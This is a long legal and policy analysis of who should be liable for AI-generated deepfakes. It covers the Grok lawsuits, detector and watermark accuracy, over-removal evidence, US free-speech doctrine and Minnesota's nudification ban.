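American courts are now considering these arguments in cases about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had posted a sexualised version. She is one of four plaintiffs in a proposed class action. Their lawyers say that Grok produced hundreds of thousands of such images before xAI restricted the feature on 8 January.

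The complaint in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026) calls Grok a "product", and its eleven claims include product liability and negligence (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*). A separate suit by Ashley St. Clair comes even closer to the theory in *Deepfake Liability* because it alleges defective design and unjust enrichment (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). xAI restricted the feature within days, which should help the plaintiffs argue that a safeguard was available, though xAI could reply that the restriction also blocked harmless edits.

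Most of these claims do not isolate the tool provider's role, because xAI both supplied the tool and published the results. The fourth plaintiff in the class action, however, alleges that her father used Grok to turn pictures of her as a child into sexual images, and nobody shared them on X. Removal requests and liability for those who pass content on would not help her, so her claim depends on whether xAI is liable for what its tool produced.

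The court in the class action has not yet ruled on that question, but a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects a suit by three Tennessee teenagers to test how far Section 230 reaches. xAI has also sued one of its own users over child sexual abuse material (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026), which would move some of the blame back to the person who made the material.

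In November, Virginia and Oregon brought the first state suits over Grok's sexual deepfakes, against SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Minnesota has banned apps that let users create such images, and xAI has so far failed to block the law (TechSpot, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*).

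### Fakes with nobody to sue

All these plaintiffs know which company's tool made the images, but many victims will not, and some fakes are not made through a company's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own computer. The developer cannot see what the model produces or switch it off.

The AI Act deals with this only in part. Article 50's marking duty covers providers of complete open-source systems but not publishers of bare models and other components, and the Commission only encourages model developers to build in marking. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a bare model, makes a deepfake of a local mayor, and posts it for fun. The developer had no duty to build in marking, the hobbyist's use was personal, and a news page that reposts the video only relays it. The fake could reach thousands of people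 without anyone having broken Article 50.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest several ways to treat companies that publish their code. The law could hold whoever removes the safeguards liable in the company's place, or it could treat the company as careful enough if its licence forbids removing them. Either rule would leave the victim to pursue someone who changed the software in private. A licence term is also easy for the company to add but won't stop anyone willing to break it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues do point out that removing safeguards takes some skill, which will put off casual users.

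A harsher rule would make developers liable for whatever people do with a published model. Few developers would then publish models, and researchers and small businesses would lose tools they use lawfully. Models already published would stay in circulation, because developers cannot recall the copies.

When a clip has lost its watermark and signed record, the victim may be unable to show which tool made it, even if the tool belongs to a large company that could pay damages. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which women with cancer sued the manufacturers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell whose pills had caused it. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have made the pills.

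Under this rule, a company with 30% of the market would pay $150 of a $500 loss unless it could show that its tool had not made the clip. This would reward companies for keeping good records of their output. But the manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas AI tools differ greatly in how easily they produce harmful fakes. A careful company with incomplete records would help pay for harm caused by a careless rival's tool, and people running open-weight models at home would pay nothing.

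### When the victim can find only the relay

Suppose only makers and tool providers owe damages, and a woman finds a defamatory synthetic video of herself on a news page. The page copied the video from an anonymous account, and the video carries no mark showing its origin.

She might get a court to order its removal even if the page was not at fault. European hosts can still face such orders when the Digital Services Act protects them from damages. In the US, Section 230 can block the order as well as damages.

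She may also be entitled to learn from the page where it got the clip. In a 1974 case brought by the drug company Norwich Pharmacal, Britain's House of Lords held that someone who innocently becomes mixed up in another person's wrongdoing must help the victim identify the wrongdoer. Customs officials therefore had to disclose who was importing a drug in breach of the company's patent. The rule fits a page that innocently passed on a clip, but the page can name only the account it copied from, and that account may have copied the clip from another. If four accounts stand between the page and the maker, she needs five disclosures. At $1,500 each in legal fees, she would spend $7,500 to find the person who owes her $500.

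A court could apply the alternative remedy in *Deepfake Liability* and make the page give up its profit from the video, which is $4 on the earlier figures.

Legislators would need a fund to compensate her in full without blaming the page. British motor insurers pay for one that compensates people hit by untraced drivers. A levy on tool providers' sales could finance a similar fund, which would also cover losses from open-weight models and from makers who cannot pay. The companies would object, with some reason, that they were paying for fakes made with software they never sold.

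Even a generous fund would not change the page's incentives. Suppose tool providers mark their output so well that a five-cent check catches 80 of every 100 fakes. Checking 10,000 items a month would cost the page $500, plus $320 in lost earnings on the 80 fakes caught, and would prevent $40,000 of harm. A page that can never be liable has no financial reason to run the check.

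## Can a relay find out that content is synthetic?

The five-cent check in that example would work only if tool providers marked nearly all their output and the page could read the marks, and neither is true yet. The earlier $1 check, which caught 60 fakes in 100, was also hypothetical, and the calculations assumed that it never flagged a genuine item. Real checks both miss fakes and flag genuine items, at rates that depend on whether the item is a video, a photograph, a recording or a piece of text.

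### Judging by eye and ear

Most relays check a clip by watching it. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking and generated 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video models. Volunteers, mostly students from technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound and could replay each one up to ten times. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes. In two other collections, made by swapping or animating faces, they caught about 70% and 75% of the fakes.

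The average covers large differences between generators. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that the open model LTX 2.3 made by animating the first frame of a real video. They also suspected 24.0% of the genuine clips, so they could hardly tell the LTX clips from genuine ones.

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos to 87 people, who judged 60% correctly. They recognized only 43% of the videos generated from a text prompt, but 79% of those animated from a still image. In DF26, the animated images were mostly the harder kind to recognize. A rule of thumb that works against one generator can fail against another, so a court could not hold relays to a fixed list of visible signs for long.

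Synthetic voices are even harder to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, and another in which people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for a human's 77% of the time. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an earlier study of social media users, which found that people also tend to overrate their ability to tell the difference. A relay's sincere confidence that a clip "looked real" is therefore weak evidence that it had reasonable grounds.

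In most of these tests, people judged a file without any context. A newsroom can also see who posted the clip, look for earlier copies and check whether the weather matches the claimed place and date. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members work together on doubtful items, and suggests that groups may do better than individuals.

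### Automatic detectors for pictures and video

Researchers usually score a detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors that scored between 76% and 94% on an established benchmark but only between 44% and 70% on the new clips.

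The main cause seems to be old training data, since all nine detectors had learned from a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. When the researchers retrained the best one on clips from a single newer model, its score rose from 67% to 97% on Grok's videos and from 77% to 96% on those from Google's Veo 3.1. Retraining it on a different model's clips lowered its average score. A regularly updated detector may therefore be much better than these results suggest, but a relay that buys one cannot easily tell which generators it currently covers.

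Detectors sometimes catch what people miss. Three of them scored between 80% and 84% on the animated LTX clips that the volunteers could not tell from real ones.

*LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on a 2026 benchmark of AI-generated and real photographs. The best scored 62%, and five did worse than chance. Most worryingly, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the synthetic images when set to flag 5% of genuine ones, or more than 3.8% when set to flag 1%.

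They then ran the detectors on 9,115 ordinary smartphone photographs. Whoever runs a detector has to choose the score at which it flags an image. With a setting based on older fakes, one detector, UnivFD, flagged only 0.2% of the real photographs but caught almost no modern fakes. With a setting based on recent fakes, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. Across all twelve detectors, settings based on recent fakes wrongly flagged 17% to 91% of the photographs. Nearly all the phones dated from before 2021, and newer ones process pictures more heavily, so this test doesn't show how the detectors would perform on photographs from current phones.

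These were free research tools, which a small page might download. Commercial services may do better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared in 2024. Even a detector that was 90% accurate on both genuine and fake items would flag 990 of the news page's genuine items a month, along with 90 fakes.

There are two further reasons to distrust advertised scores. Social media sites compress uploads, and *LITE* (2026) notes that this makes detectors markedly worse. Detectors can also learn accidental features of a test collection. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) mentions collections of scientific text in which line breaks alone were enough to tell the human passages from the machine-written ones.

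### Automatic detectors for text

Text detectors do much better on unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and on output from three recent models, and neither made a mistake. No false alarms on 200 human texts is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean roughly 150 wrongly flagged items a month on the news page.

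Both products can also label a text as "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. They wrongly labelled very few as "AI", but false alarms rose sharply when the researchers counted "mixed" labels too. For GPTZero, also counting low-confidence results raised the false alarm rate about tenfold.

Editing also causes detectors to miss AI-generated text. *Humanized but Still True?* reports that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, two open detectors caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Companies sell "humanizer" tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that one of them reduced Pangram's average score to 0.03 or 0.04. On recent texts, the correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's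 scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so running a second detector would add little.

A relay that passes on text needs AI detectors less, because a defamation claim depends on whether the text is true. Knowing that AI wrote it matters mainly where the law requires AI-generated text to be labelled.

### Watermarks

A watermark gives far fewer false alarms than a detector, but it works only if someone added one to the text. Since August 2026 the AI company Anthropic has been watermarking text from its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several words that would do equally well, and normally picks among them using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the computed numbers.

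A watermark is harder to detect in text that is short or has been edited, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a passage has 20 places where either of two words would do. Unmarked text matches the key's choice about half the time, so the chance of 20 matches is about one in a million. If an editor picks at random between the two words in half of those places, about 15 matches remain, and unmarked text has at least that many about one time in 50. A passage with 200 such places would still have about 150 matches after the same editing, which would almost never happen by chance.

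Short posts therefore escape detection. The United Nations University points out that the EU's exemption for very short text covers anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Exact material such as code and factual statements carries less of the watermark because the model has fewer choices of wording. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a complete rewrite will.

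Only some relays can check content for Claude's watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, including media, fact-checkers and regulators. Private individuals have no access, and the detector does not recognise other watermarks.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Claude watermarks its translations because it generates every word, so an accurate report that a person wrote in Portuguese carries the watermark once Claude translates it into English. Mike Masnick of Techdirt complains that this reduces many kinds of AI use to whether someone used AI at all, and he expects false accusations to follow. If the news page took translated copy from a foreign agency, it might find the watermark on every article, even though none was fake.

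Image watermarks survive ordinary handling better than deliberate attacks. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva report that a moderately well-resourced attacker can push detection below 50% for three leading kinds of watermark. They propose a demanding standard for regulators, under which a check should still find at least 70% of marks after six common changes to the file, with one false alarm in 10,000. A check that met this standard would flag about 70 fakes and one genuine item on the news page if every fake carried such a mark, but open-weight models make that unlikely.

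### Signed records and the platforms

Signed records under the C2PA standard are even easier to lose, because most ways of uploading a file strip them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A clip from social media will therefore often arrive without a signed record.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) tested whether four social media platforms label AI-generated content. The researchers generated files with widely used AI tools, recorded the marks in each file, uploaded the files, and checked after 24 hours whether the platforms had added an AI label. The paper's subtitle, *How Social Media Platforms (Do Not) Label AI and Deepfake Content under EU law*, summarizes the result.

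The marks the researchers found before uploading varied by tool. A video from Google's Gemini had a signed record, an invisible watermark called SynthID and a visible mark. Images from OpenAI and Runway also contained SynthID. Grok's image had a signed record but no watermark that the researchers' checks could find, and Meta's had only a line of metadata. A screenshot would leave something to detect in the Gemini, OpenAI and Runway files, but nothing in the Grok and Meta images. The researchers used four separate checking tools and visual inspection to look for all these signals, which is a lot to expect of someone forwarding a picture to a friend.

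In *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, said they identify AI content by finding marks that the tools attached. This method doesn't work on a file that has lost its marks. Some platforms, including Pinterest, also use detectors, but only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose human-made work they had mislabelled.

### The news page with false alarms

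Suppose the page's $1 check still catches 60% of synthetic items but also flags 5% of genuine ones. The page gets 10,000 items a month, 100 of them synthetic, so the check flags 60 synthetic items and 495 genuine ones. Only about 11% of the 555 flagged items are synthetic. Of the 9,445 that pass, 40 are synthetic, or about 0.4%.

If the page is strictly liable, it will drop every flagged item, because an 11% chance of causing $500 of harm means about $54 in expected damages, and the item earns $4. The remaining items earn $37,780. After paying $10,000 for checking and $20,000 in damages for the 40 fakes the check missed, the page keeps $7,780, or about $0.78 an item, compared with $1 when the check made no false alarms.

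The page could examine flagged items more closely instead of dropping them. But even a perfect second check would save only the 495 genuine items, which earn $1,980 in total. The check would therefore be worth at most $3.57 per flagged item, which is too little to justify a telephone call.

The next table applies some of the measured rates to the same page, as if all its items were of the kind tested.

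| Check | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine items flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged items that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented check | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| A person watching a short silent video | 53 | 2,376 | 2% |
| The best open image detector at a 5% false-alarm rate | 14 | 495 | 3% |
| Open text detectors, unedited AI text | 91–94 | 99 | 48–49% |
| Open text detectors, human text that AI rewrote | 15–31 | 99 | 13–24% |

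The image detector catches 13.5 fakes in 100, which prevents about 68 cents of harm an item. If it cost $1 an item, it would fail Learned Hand's test, and a careful page could skip it. Under strict liability the page would lose money even if the detector were free. For photographs from unknown sources, the page is therefore closer to the earlier example with no available check, where it closed under strict liability but could carry on under negligence. Supporters of a reasonable-mistake defence cannot rely on a good automatic check for pictures today, so they have to rely on checks of the source.

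### Proving it in court

A victim also has trouble establishing afterwards that an item is synthetic. Under strict liability she doesn't have to prove that the relay was careless, but she still has to prove that the item is synthetic if her claim depends on it.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that a test result should be enough to put digital evidence before a court if it is at least 10 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. They are mainly concerned with showing that evidence is authentic, but the same calculation applies to an alarm that content is synthetic. The news page's check flags 60% of synthetic items and 5% of genuine ones, a ratio of 12, so it would pass. Yet when it flags a randomly chosen item, there is still an 89% chance that the item is genuine.

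Items that reach court have usually drawn a complaint, so they are not a random sample. In the earlier example of false notices, a complaint raised the chance that an item was synthetic to about 45%. If the detector also flags the item, and its errors are independent of the complainants', the chance rises to about 91%. That would satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities. If a criminal court convicted on the same evidence, about one in eleven of the people convicted would be innocent.

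New Hampshire had its first deepfake trial in 2026. Prosecutors accused the influencer Jaxen Cole of creating, distributing and presenting an audio likeness of a police officer in February 2025, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. In September 2026 the jury found him not guilty on both felony counts, Bob Martin reported in the same paper (*Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated.

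That may be right, but a not-guilty verdict doesn't show which part of the case failed. The New Hampshire statute requires a deepfake of an identifiable person, a defendant who acted "knowingly", and a purpose such as embarrassing or defaming that person. The jury could have doubted any of these. Strict liability would have removed the arguments about knowledge and purpose, but prosecutors would still have had to prove that the recording was a deepfake.

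A victim's case is easier when the claim does not depend on the content being AI-generated. A woman who appears in a video taking a bribe can show that she was in another city that day, without explaining how the video was made. Liability under the TAKE IT DOWN Act depends on consent, not on how the content was made. Proof of synthetic origin is hardest to avoid under laws like the one Dennett proposes, which would prohibit passing on a fake whether or not it caused harm.

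Retraining raised one detector's score on Grok's videos from 67% to 97%, so a tool that would have missed a clip when a page posted it may catch it easily by the time of the trial. A court deciding whether the page was careless should consider what the tools could do on the day of posting.

### What to expect of relays today

Private individuals who share a clip with friends cannot use most of the available tools. It is fair to expect them not to ignore or crop out a visible AI label, and to take a clip down when they learn it is fake. If they had to judge by eye, they would do little better than guessing.

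Anyone who relays content as a business can do more. Reading a signed record costs almost nothing, and Anthropic offers a free checker for the records its own models attach. These checks find few fakes now, but they are rarely wrong about AI involvement when they do, so a business has little excuse for skipping them. They should become more useful as tool providers extend marking to their older models, which Anthropic says it is working on.

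Which checks are worth paying for depends on how much harm a clip could do. Suppose one in 50 clips that accuse a named person is fake, and each fake does $5,000 of harm. The expected harm is then $100 a clip, so a $20 telephone call to the person or the source is worth making even if it would expose only a quarter of the fakes. The call would not be worth making for a harmless clip, such as one of a dancing dog.

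| Content | Small news page | Large newsroom or agency | Large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Read marks and look for earlier copies | Also ask for the original file | Read marks automatically, keep them and show them |
| Video | The same, and contact the source before posting anything that could ruin someone | Also question whoever filmed it, and use detectors to decide what staff examine first | The same as for photographs, with detectors to pick items for human review |
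| Audio | Call the speaker or their office on a number from another source | The same, and keep a record of the call | Read marks, and act quickly when the speaker objects |
| Text | Check the accusations, quotations and citations | The same, with watermark checks where a label is required | Read marks where tool providers give access |

Courts should not treat someone as careless just for lacking a picture or video detector, or excuse them just because a detector did not flag the clip. A business that uses a detector should treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, since most alarms are likely to be false. A large newsroom can afford to ask them, but a page that earns $4 an item mostly cannot. If such a page is considering a damaging clip from an unknown account, with no marks and no earlier copies, the only protection it can afford is to leave the clip out.

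## Deterrence, over-removal and free-speech limits

A page that leaves out a damaging clip from an unknown account protects someone from serious harm if the clip is fake, but deprives readers of a true report if it is genuine. Strict liability makes the page pay for the fakes it posts but adds no penalty for leaving out genuine items, and readers can't sue over the omission. Critics therefore expect strict liability to suppress more lawful content than its supporters admit.

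### What readers lose

Suppose an average item on the news page is worth $3 to its readers beyond what the page can charge for. The page earns $4 on the item and causes $5 of expected harm, so relaying it unchecked has a net benefit of $4 + $3 − $5 = $2, or $20,000 a month. A strictly liable page receives only the $4 and pays the $5, so it closes, as it did when readers gained nothing. This time closing is a mistake because the net benefit is lost.

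Shavell's finding that strict liability produces the right amount of an activity assumes that the injurer receives everything the activity is worth. The page ought to close if the expected harm from an item exceeds the page's earnings on it plus the readers' extra gain, but under strict liability it closes as soon as the expected harm exceeds its earnings alone. If each fake does $500 of harm, the page closes once more than 0.8% of its items are fake, although it is worth keeping open until the share reaches 1.4%. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), the law professor Assaf Hamdani argued similarly that strictly liable internet service providers will block too much of their users' speech, because they collect only a small part of what it is worth.

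A page that faces no liability makes the opposite mistake and stays open however many of its items are fake, so the deterrence argument still holds for the worst relays. Of the page's two feeds, one has 1.8% fakes and the other 0.2%. Items from the worse feed cause an average of $9 of harm each and are worth only $7 to the page and its readers combined, so the page should drop that feed. Items from the better feed are also worth $7 each but cause an average of only $1 of harm. A strictly liable page that can tell the feeds apart drops the worse one and keeps the better one, and everyone together gains $30,000 a month.

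The argument also holds if the page can buy a decent check. With the $1 check that catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items, a strictly liable page keeps $7,780 a month after paying damages, so it stays open. Readers gain $28,335 from the 9,445 items that pass. The total is $36,115, far more than the $20,000 from posting everything unchecked. Negligence liability would produce the same total, because a court would expect the page to run the check.

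Readers lose less if they can get the same news elsewhere. If another source supplied more than two thirds of what the page gave them, closing the page would again be the better outcome. The 39 other pages running the same clip don't count as substitutes, because strict liability would close them too. The substitute has to be a relay that can afford the liability, such as a newsroom buying from an agency that guarantees its pictures.

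If a page shares photographs from unknown sources that nobody guarantees, the tested detectors are too weak for it to stay open under strict liability. Strict liability then works well only if readers gain less than $1 an item. Nobody has measured that gain, which surely differs between a page that covers a flood and one that recycles celebrity clips.

The $3 average also does not show the effect on the items that matter most. Suppose the check flags a clip of a politician taking a bribe, and there is an 11% chance that the clip is fake. If it is genuine, the public gains $1,000 from seeing it, and if it is fake, the politician loses $5,000. Posting it has an expected benefit of $890 and an expected harm of $550, but the page would earn only $4 and might owe $5,000, so it drops the clip. A page that can call the politician's office first may do better, but the politician will deny a genuine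 clip as readily as a fake one.

### Mistaken copyright takedowns

The best evidence of over-removal comes from copyright. American law protects online services from damages for their users' infringements if, among other conditions, they remove material promptly after a proper notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, is based partly on a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that an archive had collected over six months, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the requests, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own, and a further 28% raised other questions, such as whether the use was lawful.

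The study counted doubtful requests, and Google may have refused some of them. A few researchers have tested removals directly by complaining about plainly lawful material. In 2004, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom placed a nineteenth-century text by Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten hosting companies. It then complained in the name of an invented society, and seven companies removed the text. Rishabh Dara of India's Centre for Internet and Society sent deliberately flawed notices to seven intermediaries in 2011, and six removed more than the law required. The samples are tiny, but in both tests most companies chose to remove lawful posts rather than examine the complaint.

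If complaints about the news page's items were as accurate as the copyright requests, 80 correct reports would come with between 4 and 39 mistaken ones, depending on how many of the doubtful requests were wrong. That is far fewer than the 99 mistaken reports in the earlier example. However, a host can compare a film with the studio's original, but often has nothing to compare when someone complains that a video is synthetic. Copyright notices also usually come from companies that send many of them and have less reason to lie than a politician caught on camera.

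These findings concern liability after notice. Strict liability might cause more over-removal, because a relay would have to drop doubtful items before anyone complained. But it would also make false notices less effective, since a relay that is liable for fakes even without notice gains no immunity by obeying every complaint. The relay would still want to remove an item if a complaint made it look more likely to be fake.

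### FOSTA

The US Congress passed FOSTA in 2018 to fight sex trafficking. The Act removed part of the immunity that Section 230 gives online services and made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run a service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Two days after the Senate passed the bill, and before the president signed it, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, where most people with listings were looking for a date. The company said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services.

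The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime in FOSTA only once by that March. It also found that the online commercial sex market had scattered across more sites, some of them abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers, and about 72% of the 98 who answered online reported greater economic instability after the law changed. The survey relied on volunteers and had no comparison group. It also cannot separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the government's seizure of Backpage, the market's largest advertising site, a few days before the president signed the law.

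Craigslist's decision is the more useful evidence. FOSTA's crime required intent, but Craigslist still closed its personals section, which was mostly lawful speech, because the penalty was severe, the wording was vague and the section earned the company little. Strict liability would remove even the defence of lacking intent. But a moderate award of damages is much less frightening than prison, and a page whose whole business is relaying video can't give up video as easily as Craigslist gave up personals. Five years after the personals closed, a federal appeals court narrowed FOSTA by reading its central phrase as covering only people who aid and abet prostitution.

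### Voller and readers' comments

In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), the High Court of Australia came closer to strict liability. Dylan Voller, whose treatment in youth detention had been national news, sued three media companies over comments that readers had left beneath stories on the companies' Facebook pages. The judges held, by five to two, that the companies were publishers of those comments even if they did not know about them, because they had set up the pages and invited people to respond. The companies could still raise defences, including innocent dissemination, so the ruling did not decide whether they were liable.

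CNN soon blocked Australians from its Facebook pages, and some Australian politicians, including Tasmania's premier, turned off comments on posts. These are individual cases reported by journalists, and nobody seems to have compared the comments lost with the defamation prevented. By 2024, some Australian states and territories had moved toward a notice rule, giving intermediaries a defence if they ran an accessible complaints system and took reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint.

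Voller's case is closer to the news page's position than a copyright takedown is, because the companies chose to run the pages and had received no complaint from him before he sued. A moderator can read a comment and see that it accuses someone of a crime, but may watch a synthetic video without noticing anything wrong. A similar ruling on relayed video would therefore probably lead cautious outlets to restrict more. But an outlet can close comments and still publish its stories, whereas relays that depend on other people's footage would have a stronger reason to look for better suppliers before giving up.

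All three bodies of evidence count lawful speech that disappeared or was at risk, but none measures how much harm liability prevented. They give good reason to expect over-removal, but they can't show that it outweighs the benefit of liability.

### The American constitutional rule

American courts can rule without that calculation. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a Los Angeles bookseller had gone to jail over an obscene book. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could punish the sale of such books, but it struck down the ordinance because it applied regardless of what the seller knew. Booksellers would have stocked only books they had inspected, which would have kept lawful books off the shelves too. The judge in CompuServe's case relied on this decision.

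Justice Brennan rejected the state's comparison to food sellers, who are strictly liable for bad food, because the Constitution does not protect the distribution of food as it protects the distribution of books. This is an obstacle to copying the food law's guaranty clause for relays, since a relay without a guaranty would be strictly liable for speech. The Court did not decide how much the bookseller had to know or whether an honest mistake should always be an excuse.

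*Smith* was a criminal case, but *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) applied similar reasoning to damages, because a large award can deter a newspaper from publishing as much as a prosecution can. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) dealt with defamation of private people. A magazine had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", and its managing editor had not checked the article, which came from an outside writer. The Court held that states could set their own standard of liability in such cases "so long as they do not impose liability without fault", but could not allow presumed or punitive damages unless the publisher knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

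Later cases have filled in the rule, which now varies with the kind of speech:

| Claim or offence | Least fault the Constitution allows |
|---|---|
| Defamation of a public official or public figure | Knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was, with clear and convincing proof |
| Defamation of a private person on a matter of public concern | Carelessness, with damages only for proven injury unless there was knowledge or recklessness |
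| Defamation of a private person on a purely private matter | Unsettled, though a court may award presumed and punitive damages without proof of recklessness |
| Threats | Recklessness about whether others would take the words as a threat |
| Obscenity | Knowledge of what the material contains, but not that it is legally obscene |
| Child sexual abuse material | Some guilty knowledge, even though the material itself has no protection |

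In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court set recklessness as the minimum mental state for punishing threats. As in *Smith*, it reasoned that people unsure where the line is will keep well away from it, so the law has to leave a margin around lawful speech. It rejected a stricter standard because that would protect too many people who frighten others.

An American court therefore could not make the news page pay for a defamatory deepfake of a private citizen on a public matter if the page had taken reasonable care. If the deepfake showed a politician, carelessness alone would not make the page liable. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the truth, although a jury may infer such doubts if the whole story rests on an unverified anonymous telephone call. The modern equivalent is a clip from an anonymous account that accuses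 a senator of a crime. Section 230 may block the claim before a court reaches these questions.

These rules set the minimum fault required for speech that causes a recognised kind of harm. A ban on passing on synthetic content even when it harms nobody would face a different test. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehood alone as unprotected. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means it must be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which means it must promote a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Dennett's ban on "passing along" counterfeit people would probably count as content-based, since it depends on what a message conveys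 about its source. Limiting it to people who knowingly deceive would make it easier to defend.

Strict liability can still apply to some relays in the US if the duty does not depend on what the content expresses, such as a duty not to strip provenance data. The constitutional rule binds only American courts. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015) that a news site could be made to pay €320 for failing to remove readers' threats and hate speech on its own initiative. A year later, it found that Hungary had violated free expression by holding two website operators liable for comments that were offensive but contained no hate speech or threats.

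### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has imposed something close to liability without fault on companies that supply tools. Its ban on "nudification" forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The ban applies only if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages. The ban passed with only one legislator voting against it and took effect on 1 August 2026.

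The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts how three women told legislators that a man they had known and trusted for years had made sexual images of them and of more than 80 others. One of the women had taken care never to have nude pictures of herself. The state also relies on an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children, in the first 11 days of its one-click editing tool.

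xAI sued on 27 July. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping such images and says that its own rules already forbid them. Its complaint is that it can owe half a million dollars for a picture that a user made by evading its safeguards. The law professor Jeff Kosseff agreed that the law is "basically strict liability" in an interview, MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Kosseff added that it applies even if the person shown consented, that "intimate part" includes the inner thigh, and that it can cover satire of public officials. He thought Minnesota would still have an easier case than California, whose law on deceptive election content a court had largely blocked, because intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech.

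Much of the worry comes from the size of the penalty. If a company earns one cent per image edit, a $500,000 penalty exceeds its earnings unless fewer than one edit in 50 million results in a violation. A penalty far above the harm can make up for violations that go unpunished. If each violation causes $500 of harm and the state penalises one in 1,000, a $500,000 penalty would match the total harm. But the statute does not tie the penalty to the chance of detection, and it sets the same maximum for a company with good safeguards as for one that advertises its tool for undressing strangers in photos.

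Minnesota answered that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. It argued that a feature that undresses people in photographs is no more speech than a lock pick, and that any free-speech rights belong to the users. The state also argued that xAI cannot speak for users whose conduct the company itself prohibits and whom it has sued. As for satire, the definition excludes pictures that nobody would take for real, and the law exempts work that involves substantial human skill, so a person can still make a picture by hand.

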